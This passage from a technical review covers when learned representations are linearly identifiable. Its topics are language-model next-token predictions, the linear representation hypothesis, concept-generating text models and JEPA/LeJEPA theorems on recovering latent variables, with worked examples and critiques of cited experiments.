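The derivation shows that, under the diversity condition, both models' representations are linear functions of the same token log-odds. If those log-odds depend on the cup's position a only through its cube, both models represent a³. A linear probe can then recover a³ exactly but can only approximate a, and it does badly near the middle of the track, where a³ hardly changes. Whether log-odds vary linearly with anything a person would recognise depends on how the text was produced, so theorems that link representations to human concepts have to make assumptions about that process.

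If two models assign the same next-token probabilities, the effective parts of their representations differ only by a linear transformation. Zero prediction error in a JEPA constrains the representation much less, because a collapsed encoder, which maps every input to the same vector, also achieves it.

The guarantee also covers only the final layer. Earlier layers affect the token scores through further nonlinear computation, so the log-odds don't give linear equations for them. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends a weaker, approximate kind of identifiability to those layers. Some of the evidence for relational linearity that Marconato and colleagues cite comes from these earlier layers, where their theorem doesn't apply.

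### Nearly equal predictions can hide different representations

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same distribution. Marconato and colleagues point out that the models might not learn the true distribution even from unlimited data. A model with a fixed number of coordinates may be unable to express it, and a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, even when the resulting sequence never occurs in real text. So the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly equal representations.

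Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, show that two models can have close output distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. The KL divergence from one model to another is how much the average cross-entropy loss increases when we predict text generated by the first model using the second model's probabilities instead of the first's own, so it is the natural measure for models trained on cross-entropy.

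Their construction works with four tokens in two dimensions, so we add "shelf" to the list of words. In the first model, the token vectors lie on a circle of radius ρ, with "left" at 0 degrees, "right" at 90, "floor" at 180 and "shelf" at 270. Each context has a representation of length 1 that points straight at its most likely next word. The second model swaps "right" and "floor", moving both their token vectors and the context representations that point at them. Each context still points at the same word, but the words have different neighbours.

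In a context that favors "left", both models give "left" the same high probability. They differ only on the unlikely words. The first model gives "right" a higher probability than "floor", and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence is about 0.13 when ρ is 3. It falls to about 0.0005 when ρ is 10, because the unlikely words then have almost no probability. Raising ρ doesn't change the representations of the contexts, and no matrix turns one model's set into the other's. Such a matrix would have to keep the "left" contexts at (1, 0), so it would also have to keep any context at (−1, 0) in place. But the swap moves that context to (0, 1).

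Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind. As they increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

The KL divergence weights each token by its probability, whereas the identifiability proof treats all log-odds alike. If one model gives "shelf" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-odds differ by about 6.9, but the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. Cross-entropy training therefore does very little to correct errors in such log-odds, although the proof may use them to determine the matrix.

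Some theory suggests that training pushes models towards this case. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarizes earlier work on linear models with fixed context vectors. In those models, gradient descent fits the log-odds among the words that can follow a context, while the parameters keep growing along a direction that separates those words from all the others. This growth resembles the increasing ρ in the construction, though a linear model is much simpler than a full language model.

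Nielsen and colleagues also looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave the networks two-dimensional representations so that they could plot them. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. These two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

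This is good evidence that equally accurate networks can arrange their classes differently. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's more surprising claim, because the two networks' predictions weren't close. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, nearly as large as the losses. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces arbitrary choices about which classes sit next to each other, and a model with hundreds of dimensions has more room.

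They also trained networks between 16 and 256 units wide on synthetic data, with up to 20 random seeds each. The wider networks had more similar representations, and the similarity varied less from seed to seed. This fits what Roeder and colleagues saw with larger networks, and suggests that scale may make representations more similar even where no theorem guarantees it.

### Measuring closeness by log-odds

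A distance that counts unlikely tokens should do better if the trouble comes from ignoring them. Nielsen and colleagues define one that compares how the two models' log-probabilities vary across contexts and tokens. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the models' representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of coordinates in a representation and a dissimilarity of 0 means the representations are equivalent. For a model with 768 coordinates, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 were too far apart for the bound to be useful.

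A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure. This is the root mean squared difference between the two models' token scores, after centring each model's scores to average zero in each context. A small distance guarantees similar representations, but how small it must be depends on the token vectors. If some direction in the representation barely changes any score, two models can differ greatly along it while their scores stay close. The guarantee is therefore weak for a model that only just meets the diversity condition.

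The follow-up also asks whether the KL divergence can ever be enough. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, the squared distance between their scores is at most

(4 (log τ)² / τ) × the KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound doesn't meaningfully limit the distance in practice.

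They tested the practical consequences with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. They trained the teacher to classify synthetic bird images into 33 classes and to represent visual attributes, such as crest colour, in a way that a linear probe could read. They then trained some students to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher and others to match its scores directly.

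| | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute score differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared score differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right. The student trained on KL divergence was the best of the four at predicting the class, but it had almost none of the structure that made the attributes linearly readable in the teacher.

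This result doesn't isolate the effect in the theorem. The students trained on scores also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimize that divergence. Part of that student's failure may come from the difficulty of optimizing the KL objective, and not from small KL divergence allowing different representations. The experiments used image classifiers, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

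They acknowledge that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in networks trained with cross-entropy, and suggest that the early phase of training may partly explain this. If an auditor has validated a probe on one language model, a matching loss on another model is not enough to justify reusing the probe there. The auditor can check directly by fitting the matrix A on some contexts and testing it on others, including contexts where the audited property varies.

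## When do token-trained representations match human concepts?

Two language models that make the same predictions have the same final-layer representation up to a linear transformation, because both encode the log-odds of the next token. Whether those log-odds correspond to concepts a person would recognise, such as the language or tense of a sentence, depends on how words express those concepts. The best-known claim about this is the linear representation hypothesis, that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in their representation space.

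Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers had used "linear representation hypothesis" for three different claims. The first is that pairs of words differing only in the same concept differ by parallel vectors, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man". The second is that a linear probe can read the concept from the representation of a context. The third is that adding a suitable steering vector to that representation changes the concept without changing others.

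### Directions, probes and steering vectors

The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of two genders and two languages. Suppose a model gives them the token vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Going from male to female adds (1, 0) in both languages, and going from English to French adds (1, 1) for both genders, so gender and language are each a direction among the token vectors.

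The direction for gender also works as a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi" both equal f(x)·(1, 0). Park and colleagues prove the general version, in which the log-odds of different word pairs may be different positive multiples of the same quantity.

A concept's steering vector can differ in direction from both the concept's direction and its probe. If we add (1, 0), the gender direction, to the representation of a context, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise by 1, but so do the log-odds of "roi" against "king". To change gender without changing language, we need a vector whose dot product with (1, 0) is positive and whose dot product with (1, 1), the language direction, is zero, such as (1, −1).

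Finding the steering vector this way requires the directions of all the other concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the gender of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is independent of its language. This assumption still leaves a family of solutions, and they admit they have no principle for choosing among them. They choose to multiply the concept's direction by the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors. For the four words above, this gives (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1).

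The shortcut amounts to choosing how to measure angles, which next-token training does not determine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most were grammatical, such as singular and plural, and four were translations between languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words aligned with the concept's average direction much more closely than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats". When the researchers added the steering vector for gender to the context "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most probable next word.

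This method works only for concepts that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park later extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

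Park and colleagues also report that most unrelated concepts have nearly perpendicular vectors. The later paper describes a right angle between the vector for a broad concept, such as animal, and the difference between that vector and the one for a narrower concept, such as mammal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the geometry in both papers appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the right angles between unrelated concepts are weak evidence. The parallel word pairs are better evidence because Park and colleagues compared them with random pairs.

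### Concepts that generate text

These theorems describe what follows if a concept has a direction. They don't explain why it would have one. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to derive the linear structure from a model of how text arises. In their model the latent variables are discrete concepts, such as topic or tense, and a configuration z gives a value to each. The configuration generates both the context x and the next token y, and once we know z, the context says nothing more about the token. Hence

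p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) p(z | x), summed over all configurations z.

The factor p(z | x) is the posterior probability of a configuration given the context. The concepts may depend on one another in any way, and they need not be fully recoverable from the text.

If gender and language are the only concepts, there are four configurations. If each configuration has exactly one word, the probability of that word equals the posterior probability of the configuration. The first context below is probably English and probably about a man. The second might come from a report about either the English king or the French queen.

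| Configuration | Word | Posterior in context 1 | Its logarithm | Posterior in context 2 | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, male | king | 0.63 | −0.46 | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| English, female | queen | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| French, male | roi | 0.07 | −2.66 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| French, female | reine | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.45 | −0.80 |

In context 1, the probability of a woman is 0.30, and the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are −0.85. With the token vectors from before, the representation has to be (−0.85, −1.35). A probe for gender outputs −0.85, which measures how strongly the context suggests a woman. If more text raised that probability to 0.99, the probe would output 4.60, although the person's gender hadn't changed. The representation contains the model's uncertainty about the concept. If a context gives no clue to gender, the probe's output is near zero, even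 if the person described is a queen.

Liu and colleagues generalise this to

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b,

where ℓ is the number of configurations, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector.

### Where the approximation comes from

Bayes' rule gives, for any configuration z,

log p(y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | z) − log p(z | x, y).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on z, so we can average the right-hand side over configurations with any weights we like. Liu and colleagues use p(z | y), the probability of each configuration given the token alone. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ then turns the left-hand side into a difference of softmax scores:

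f(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)) = Σ [p(z | y) − p(z | y₀)] log p(z | x) + constant − [h_y(x) − h_y₀(x)],

where h_y(x) is the average of log p(z | x, y) with weights p(z | y). The diversity condition, which the comparison of two language models also needed, supplies enough tokens to solve these equations for f(x). Without the h terms, the solution is exactly the formula with A and b.

In the four-word example, the h terms are zero because each word determines the configuration. Now suppose English writers also use "monarch", equally often for men and women. After reading "monarch" in context 1, the person is a man with probability 0.7 and a woman with probability 0.3, so h is the average of log 0.7 and log 0.3, which is −0.78. In an English context where the person is a woman with probability 0.99, h is −2.31. Because h changes with the context, we can't absorb it into the constant. It changes because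 the probability of "monarch" is a sum over two configurations, and the logarithm of that sum doesn't split into a separate term for each configuration.

Liu and colleagues add two conditions to make the h terms cancel. Let ε be the probability that the most likely configuration is wrong once we have seen both context and token. The total-variation condition says that the tokens used in the proof imply nearly the same distribution over configurations. Half the sum of the absolute differences between p(z | y) and p(z | y₀) must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. The coverage condition says that replacing y₀ by y changes log p(z | x, y) by at most δ for any relevant configuration. The leftover term is then at most about

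2 × (total-variation distance) × |log ε| + δ,

which goes to zero as ε and δ do.

The coverage condition is restrictive because it also limits how much the log-odds of two tokens can vary across contexts, which is what the theorem is supposed to explain. By Bayes' rule, the change that the condition bounds equals log[p(y | z)/p(y₀ | z)] minus the log-odds of y against y₀ in the context. If that difference never exceeds δ, the log-odds can vary by at most 2δ across all contexts. As δ shrinks, this variation shrinks along with the bound on the error, and the proof doesn't show that the error becomes small relative to the variation. The formula is most convincing at the opposite extreme, where each token identifies its configuration, as in the four-word example. There the total-variation distance between tokens is at its maximum of 1, and the h terms vanish even without the coverage condition.

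### What the mixture can hide

In context 2, the probability of a woman and the probability of French are both 0.5. They are also both 0.5 in a context where all four words are equally likely, although the predictions are quite different. Two coordinates with the token vectors above can't represent context 2, because they force the log-odds of "reine" against "king" to equal the sum of the log-odds of "queen" and "roi" against "king". That sum is about −4.4, but the correct value is 0. The model needs a third coordinate to represent how the two concepts are correlated.

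The log-odds of a single concept is also not generally a linear function of the log posteriors, since the probability of a woman is the sum of the probabilities of two configurations. To explain probes and steering, Liu and colleagues assume that the context makes one configuration almost certain, then show that the joint posterior is close, in KL divergence, to a product of separate posteriors for each concept. But A multiplies log posteriors, and a small KL divergence still allows large errors in the logarithms of improbable configurations. If the posteriors of the four words are 0.989, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.001, the divergence from the product is only 0.0025, yet the log posterior of "reine" differs from the product's value by 3.3. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) builds on the same model and tries to unmix the representation into log posteriors of individual concepts.

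The matrix A may also lose information. It has one row per coordinate of the representation and one column per configuration of the concepts, and m binary concepts have 2^m configurations. Representations in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 have 4,096 coordinates, so A cannot be invertible for 13 binary concepts, which have 8,192 configurations. Different posteriors can then produce the same representation, so the result is weaker than linear identifiability.

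Single concepts may still be readable when the full posterior isn't. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store a number of linearly decodable features that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Tests in simulations and language models

Liu and colleagues first simulated three binary concepts that generate binary observations, and trained a network to predict a hidden observation from the rest. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts from the network's representation more accurately as the number of observations grew. This fits the theory, because more observations leave less doubt about the concepts' values. The classifiers also worked with four to eight concepts and randomly generated dependencies among them. These results show that the concepts are linearly separable in the representation, but not whether the representation is linear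 in log posteriors.

For trained models, they reused the word pairs from Park and colleagues. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, they averaged the difference between the representations of paired words and trained a linear classifier for each of the 27 concepts. Each classifier's weights mostly lined up with the difference vector for its own concept and not with the others, so the matrix of dot products was close to the identity. The pattern held when they used half of the word pairs for the differences and the other half for the classifiers.

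The theory predicts this result, but so would many other theories. When points form two compact clusters, a linear classifier's weight vector tends to point roughly from one cluster's centre to the other's, whether or not the coordinates are log posteriors.

They also propose a test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are used to look for concepts without labels. If the representation is a linear mixture of log posteriors, an SAE feature that represents one concept should track a supervised probe for that concept. For each of the 27 concepts, they took the best-matching of 32,768 features and correlated its exponential with the probe's output. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

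| Type of SAE | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| Batch-top-k | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| p-annealing | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Structured (their own) | 0.752 | 0.771 |

Their structured SAE adds a term that encourages features to vary together, since real concepts often do. It scores about 0.01 higher than the p-annealing version. In the larger model, its scores for individual concepts range from 0.51 for things and their parts to 0.995 for pronouns and their possessives. The pronoun score means little because the data contain only four pronoun pairs, and among 32,768 features some will probably match eight words by chance.

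### When classes are clusters in a continuous space

A classifier trained with cross-entropy uses the same softmax as a language model, with classes in place of tokens. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that such a classifier can recover continuous latent variables themselves, not just probabilities about them. They assume that each class y has a centre v_y on a sphere and that the latent vectors of its examples scatter around this centre with density proportional to exp(κ v_y·z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster.

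If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of y against y′ for an image with latent vector z are κ z·(v_y − v_y′). The best classifier has to reproduce these log-odds as differences between its logits, which are linear in f(x). Given enough well-spread classes, f(x) must then be a linear function of z. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the clusters, which already makes the log-odds linear in the latent variables.

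In simulations with 100 classes, R² was 0.998 with 5 latent dimensions, 0.972 with 10 and 0.821 with 20. With 5 dimensions, making the clusters five times as concentrated reduced R² to 0.655. When the assumed distribution was replaced, R² was still 0.996 with a normal distribution but only 0.854 with a Laplace distribution.

Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks to name the object in artificial and photographed scenes, and tested whether a linear readout of their internal representations could recover other properties. For object size in the Shapes 3D data set, the readout's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.21 for a readout from the raw pixels. For vertical position in photographs of a robot arm, the correlation was 0.71 from the representations and 0.44 from the pixels.

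Some of these successes can't come from the theorem. The three shapes in the dSprites data set appear equally often at every position. The log-odds among three classes give at most two numbers per image, and the best classifier here can ignore position. The network's representation still predicted horizontal and vertical position with a correlation of 0.99. The raw pixels already predicted position with a correlation of 0.92, so the network may have kept information that was easy to keep.

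### How training may straighten concepts

Marconato and colleagues left open why linear properties arise. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two reasons, using a model in which all concepts are binary and each token determines their values.

If the log-odds of female against male are the same in every context that leaves gender open, then changing a word's gender must change its score by the same amount in all those contexts. The differences between the vectors of paired words are then parallel, except in directions that those contexts don't use. The log-odds are constant in this way when the concepts are independent, but that is a strong assumption for real text.

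The second reason is gradient descent. When the context describes a female ruler, the correct probability of "king" is zero. A softmax can't reach zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart. The same contexts push every pair of male and female words apart in the same way, and as the vectors grow, this push comes to dominate the direction of the difference between the words in each pair. Jiang and colleagues prove that these differences become parallel in the limit, for a simplified loss with only two contexts whose representations stay fixed. When the contexts also train, from a suitable starting point, the difference between the two contexts aligns with the differences between the words. The probe and the steering vector would then point the same way without correcting for the covariance of the token vectors.

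They tested this on simulated data with three to seven concepts and random dependencies. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 to 1.00 among word differences for the same concept, and 0.97 to 0.99 between word differences and context differences. They then compared French and Spanish versions of the same sentences in LLaMA-2. The average difference between the versions lined up better with the directions of matching word pairs than with most others, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations. This experiment supports a tendency towards alignment but doesn't separate the effect of gradient descent from other causes.

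### Do the assumptions fit natural text?

Liu and colleagues assume that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. In real text, the next token often depends on exact wording. If the robot's log gives the serial number 48213 and later begins to repeat it, the next digit depends on the digits before it. We can keep the assumption by making every digit a latent variable, but then most latent variables are not concepts a person would use to describe the text.

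Liu and colleagues tried to check their conditions on trained models. They combined the outputs of the 27 probes into one set of probabilities and measured how much it varied, finding total-variation distances of 0.08 to 0.29 from a reference concept. Their stand-in for ε, which the theorem requires to be near 0, was 0.747, and higher still for 95% of inputs. They conclude that the leftover term is negligible because the product of the distance and |log ε| never exceeded 0.09, but |log ε| was small only because ε was large. With ε at 0.01, the largest product would be 1.35. The 27 concepts also aren't mutually exclusive, so probabilities that add up to one across them are a poor substitute for a posterior over configurations.

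The theory fits best when a single word determines a concept, as "reine" determines both gender and language, and most of the experiments use concepts of that kind. Researchers have also found linear structure for other kinds of concepts. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a direction that separates true from false statements across many topics, and probes that could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pre-training. Liu and colleagues' theorem covers only the last layer, but they acknowledge that linear structure often emerges in intermediate layers and sometimes fades before the output.

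## When does latent prediction recover the world's variables?

The text fixes a language model's targets, so two models that predict them identically have linearly related final layers. A JEPA computes its own targets, and even perfect prediction leaves its representation almost completely open. Suppose q(f(x_c)) = f(x_t) for every pair of observations. The swap in *Social-JEPA*, where an invertible matrix changes the encoder's output and the predictor compensates, then works equally well with any invertible function φ. If φ∘f replaces f and φ∘q∘φ⁻¹ replaces q, the new prediction is

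φ(q(φ⁻¹(φ(f(x_c))))) = φ(q(f(x_c))) = φ(f(x_t)),

which is exactly the new target, so the loss is still zero. If f recovered the cup and knife positions perfectly, φ could be the spiral, and no linear probe could read either position afterwards.

*Social-JEPA* shows that when φ is a matrix A and the loss isn't zero, the swap multiplies the loss by a factor between the squares of A's smallest and largest singular values, so a rotation leaves the loss unchanged. The paper uses this symmetry to explain why separately trained JEPAs ended up with similar representations. For models that saw the same toys from viewpoints 160 degrees apart, a fitted matrix explained 89% of the variance on held-out images.

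The symmetry shows only that linearly related solutions are equally good. At zero loss, so are nonlinearly related ones, and *Social-JEPA* states that its theory doesn't guarantee a linear relation. Its results aren't specific to latent prediction either. The contrastive method MoCo v3 reached 99% on the same toys, and shuffling all the pixels still left 62%.

### How LeJEPA restricts the representation

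Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, removed much of this freedom by dropping the predictor, so that nothing can undo φ before the comparison, and by adding SIGReg, which controls the distribution of the representations. Their loss has a single weight λ between 0 and 1:

λ × SIGReg + (1 − λ) × alignment loss.

SIGReg relies on the fact that a cloud of points has a standard Gaussian distribution exactly when its projection onto every direction does. At each training step, SIGReg draws random directions (about a thousand in the recommended settings) and projects the batch of B representations onto each one. This gives a list of numbers s₁, …, s_B per direction. The Epps–Pulley test then compares each list with a standard Gaussian:

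T = B ∫ |(1/B) Σ exp(i t s_n) − exp(−t²/2)|² exp(−t²/2) dt.

The sum is the list's empirical characteristic function, which for a large standard Gaussian sample is close to exp(−t²/2). SIGReg averages T over the directions and draws new ones at the next step.

If the encoder collapses and maps everything to zero, every s_n is 0 and the average inside the bars is 1 for all t, so T is about 0.41B, or 105 for a batch of 256. A Gaussian batch scores about 1 rather than 0 because a finite sample never matches the curve exactly. Collapse therefore no longer gives a low loss, and Balestriero and LeCun could also drop the stop-gradient and the slowly updated "teacher" copy of the encoder that many JEPAs use.

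VICReg, which controls only variances and covariances, is a special case with a weaker test. Suppose half the representations lie on one diagonal of the plane and half on the other, forming an X. Both coordinates can have unit variance and zero correlation, and each can be Gaussian by itself, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms don't penalize this arrangement. But projecting the points onto either diagonal sends half of them to zero, which the Epps–Pulley test detects.

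Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian to get representations that work well for tasks nobody has specified yet, rather than to recover latent variables. They prove that a linear probe has a higher total estimation variance when the representation's variances are unequal than when they are equal. For nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors, they show that a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction minimizes a measure of bias for a given total variance.

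Rotating the representations changes neither term of the loss, because rotation preserves both their isotropic Gaussian distribution and the distance between paired representations. The spiral also satisfies SIGReg. Whether the alignment loss excludes it depends on how the two members of a positive pair differ, so proving that the model recovers the world's variables requires assumptions about how the world changes.

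### A Gaussian world

Klindt and colleagues assume that the latent variables are independent, that their distribution is the same for both members of a pair, and that each variable changes by a fixed rule plus independent noise. Their main theorem takes the variables to be standard Gaussian, with

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, the same for every variable. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. If ρ is 0.9 and the cup is at 1, its next position has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44. The pull towards the middle exactly offsets the spreading caused by the noise.

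On the learner's side, the theorem assumes that the representation has as many coordinates as there are latent variables, N, and that SIGReg has fully succeeded, so h(z) is standard Gaussian. The map h can otherwise be anything. Each coordinate then has variance 1, and expanding the square in the alignment loss gives

L = 2N − 2 Σ E[h_i(z′) h_i(z)], summed over the N coordinates.

Minimizing the loss therefore means making each coordinate as strongly correlated as possible across the pair.

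### Why nonlinearity lowers the correlation

The proof writes each coordinate of h as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Products such as ab, the cup's position times the knife's, count as degree 2. Under a standard Gaussian these polynomials are uncorrelated, so a coordinate's variance divides into shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, one for each degree.

The noise weakens each degree by a different amount. For degree 2, averaging over the noise gives

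E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1).

The quadratic part keeps its shape and shrinks by ρ². To treat all degrees at once, Klindt and colleagues use the function exp(tz − t²/2), whose power series in t has the Hermite polynomials as coefficients (each divided by a factorial). Averaging over the noise replaces t with ρt, so the degree-d polynomial shrinks by ρ^d. Parts of different degrees remain uncorrelated across the pair. The correlation of a coordinate with itself is therefore

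w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

and since the shares add up to 1, this can't exceed ρ. It equals ρ only if w₁ = 1, when the coordinate is linear. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated with unit variance, which leaves h(z) = Qz with Q a rotation or reflection. The representation then moves from one observation to the next by the same rule as the true variables.

With ρ = 0.9 and one latent variable, making 20% of the representation's variance quadratic lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882 and raises the loss from 0.200 to 0.236. Only about 1% of the spiral's variance is linear. None is quadratic, because flipping the signs of both positions flips the signs of both outputs. The spiral's correlation is therefore at most about 0.73, and its loss for the two coordinates is at least 1.08, compared with 0.40 for a rotation.

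Real training stops short of the minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect encoder. Let δ be the excess loss over a linear map with the same total variance, and let ε be the distance between the representation's covariance matrix and the identity. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

The first term limits the nonlinear part, and the second limits how far the linear part is from a rotation. In the example, δ is 0.036 and ε is 0, so D is 0.036 / 0.18 = 0.2. The bound is then 0.24, and the true error is 0.21.

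The denominator comes from the difference between ρ and ρ². At ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss would give D = 1.8, which exceeds the variable's total variance, so the bound would be useless. When paired observations are nearly identical, a curved representation adds almost nothing to the loss.

### Planning, and what the computer checked

A short proof shows that a planner can work in rotated coordinates without producing worse plans. If the representation is a rotation of the true state, any sequence of actions produces a rotated copy of the true trajectory. If the cost function doesn't change under rotation, each plan has the same cost in both coordinate systems, so the best plan is the same. The theorem also assumes that the planner has the correct rule for how actions change the state, which the system has to learn separately.

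Klindt and colleagues checked their theorems in the proof language Lean but assumed some background lemmas. For the main theorem, these include the formula for the correlation as a sum of w_dρ^d. For the planning theorem, they include that the learned and true trajectories have matching expected costs. In *Close Read*, a critique of an earlier version of the paper, Yang, a PhD student at Rice University, comments that Lean verifies "the algebra, not the analysis".

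That description is fair, but it doesn't cast doubt on the main theorem, which Yang also accepts as correct. The assumed lemmas are standard, and the paper proves the Hermite formula by hand. On their project page, Klindt and colleagues announced that Lean had verified all the theorems and mentioned the assumed lemmas further down. The current paper states this qualification alongside the claim.

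### Why Gaussian variables are special

The converse theorem concerns encoders that only have to whiten their coordinates, as in VICReg. If every optimal encoder is linear, the latent variables must be Gaussian. The converse would follow immediately under SIGReg's stricter requirement that the encoder's output be a standard Gaussian, because a rotation of non-Gaussian independent variables isn't one.

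The proof looks at the function of a latent variable that changes most slowly over time, since that is what the alignment loss favors. For a variable with density p that diffuses with constant noise strength K, a slow function s satisfies

(K p s′)′ / p = −μs,

where primes are derivatives and μ is the rate at which s loses its correlation with the past. Substituting a straight line, s = az + b, gives K(log p)′ = −μ(z + b/a). The logarithm of the density is then a downward parabola, which makes p Gaussian. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian variables are the ones that nobody can separate.

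For other distributions, the slowest function is monotonic but curved, and the theorem rules out exactly linear recovery. If the cup diffuses between −1 and 1 and is equally likely to be anywhere, its slowest function is sin(πa/2). A straight line explains 98.6% of the variance of that curve, so an auditor would not notice the curvature. If the cup instead spends nearly all its time at one end or the other and rarely crosses, the slowest function is close to a step that indicates only which end the cup is at, so an auditor would notice that recovery is not linear.

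A second proof in the same paper covers other distributions in the limit of very small noise. If a smooth, invertible encoder has to reproduce the latent variables' distribution, then the optimal encoder preserves distances. To use this result for a non-Gaussian world, a designer would have to know that distribution in advance.

Gaussian variables alone don't guarantee recovery. In a counterexample the paper credits to Siddharth Ancha, every position between −1 and 1 changes sign before the usual drift and noise. The positions stay Gaussian, but the slow functions are different. Klindt and colleagues reply that no continuous diffusion behaves like this over a short interval.

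### Slow features and unequal speeds

Much of this mathematics comes from slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002. Their method searches for functions of a signal that vary as slowly as possible, under the constraint that the outputs have zero mean and unit variance and are uncorrelated with each other. Klindt and colleagues point out that this objective is the alignment loss with whitening.

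In 2014 Henning Sprekeler and colleagues used the theory to recover independent variables one at a time. Their algorithm finds the slowest variable, removes every function of it, and repeats. This can separate the cup from the knife if they move at different speeds. But errors build up with each round, and the method handled no more than about six variables. LeJEPA learns all its coordinates together, which scales far better but leaves them rotated, so separating them takes further assumptions.

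Learning several variables together also requires them to change at similar speeds. Suppose the cup's position has a correlation of 0.99 from one observation to the next and the knife's has 0.95. The square of the cup's position, minus its mean, then has a correlation of 0.99² = 0.980. An encoder with two whitened coordinates gets a lower loss from the cup and its square than from the cup and the knife, so it drops the knife. The encoder keeps both variables only if the faster one's correlation is above the square of the slower one's. Klindt and colleagues tested unequal speeds and found that the encoder replaced the fast variable with the second Hermite polynomial of the slow one.

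Yang argues that this condition belongs in the theorem rather than an appendix, because real variables such as position and lighting change at different rates. The theorem assumes a single ρ, so it isn't wrong, but the objection is serious for video, where an object's colour may stay the same for the whole clip while its position changes in every frame. Klindt and colleagues suggest fixing this by either extracting the variables one at a time or using a reweighted contrastive loss, which they say lowers accuracy on later tasks.

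### Tests with known variables

Klindt and colleagues first trained small networks on two Gaussian variables scrambled by the spiral and three other nonlinear maps, and in each case the encoder undid the scrambling up to a rotation. Both parts of the loss mattered. With λ at 0.5, SIGReg outweighed the alignment loss and R² fell to about zero, although the representation still looked Gaussian. With λ below 0.0001, SIGReg was too weak. The best settings, with λ at 0.001 or 0.005 and ρ at 0.9 or 0.95, gave an R² above 0.97.

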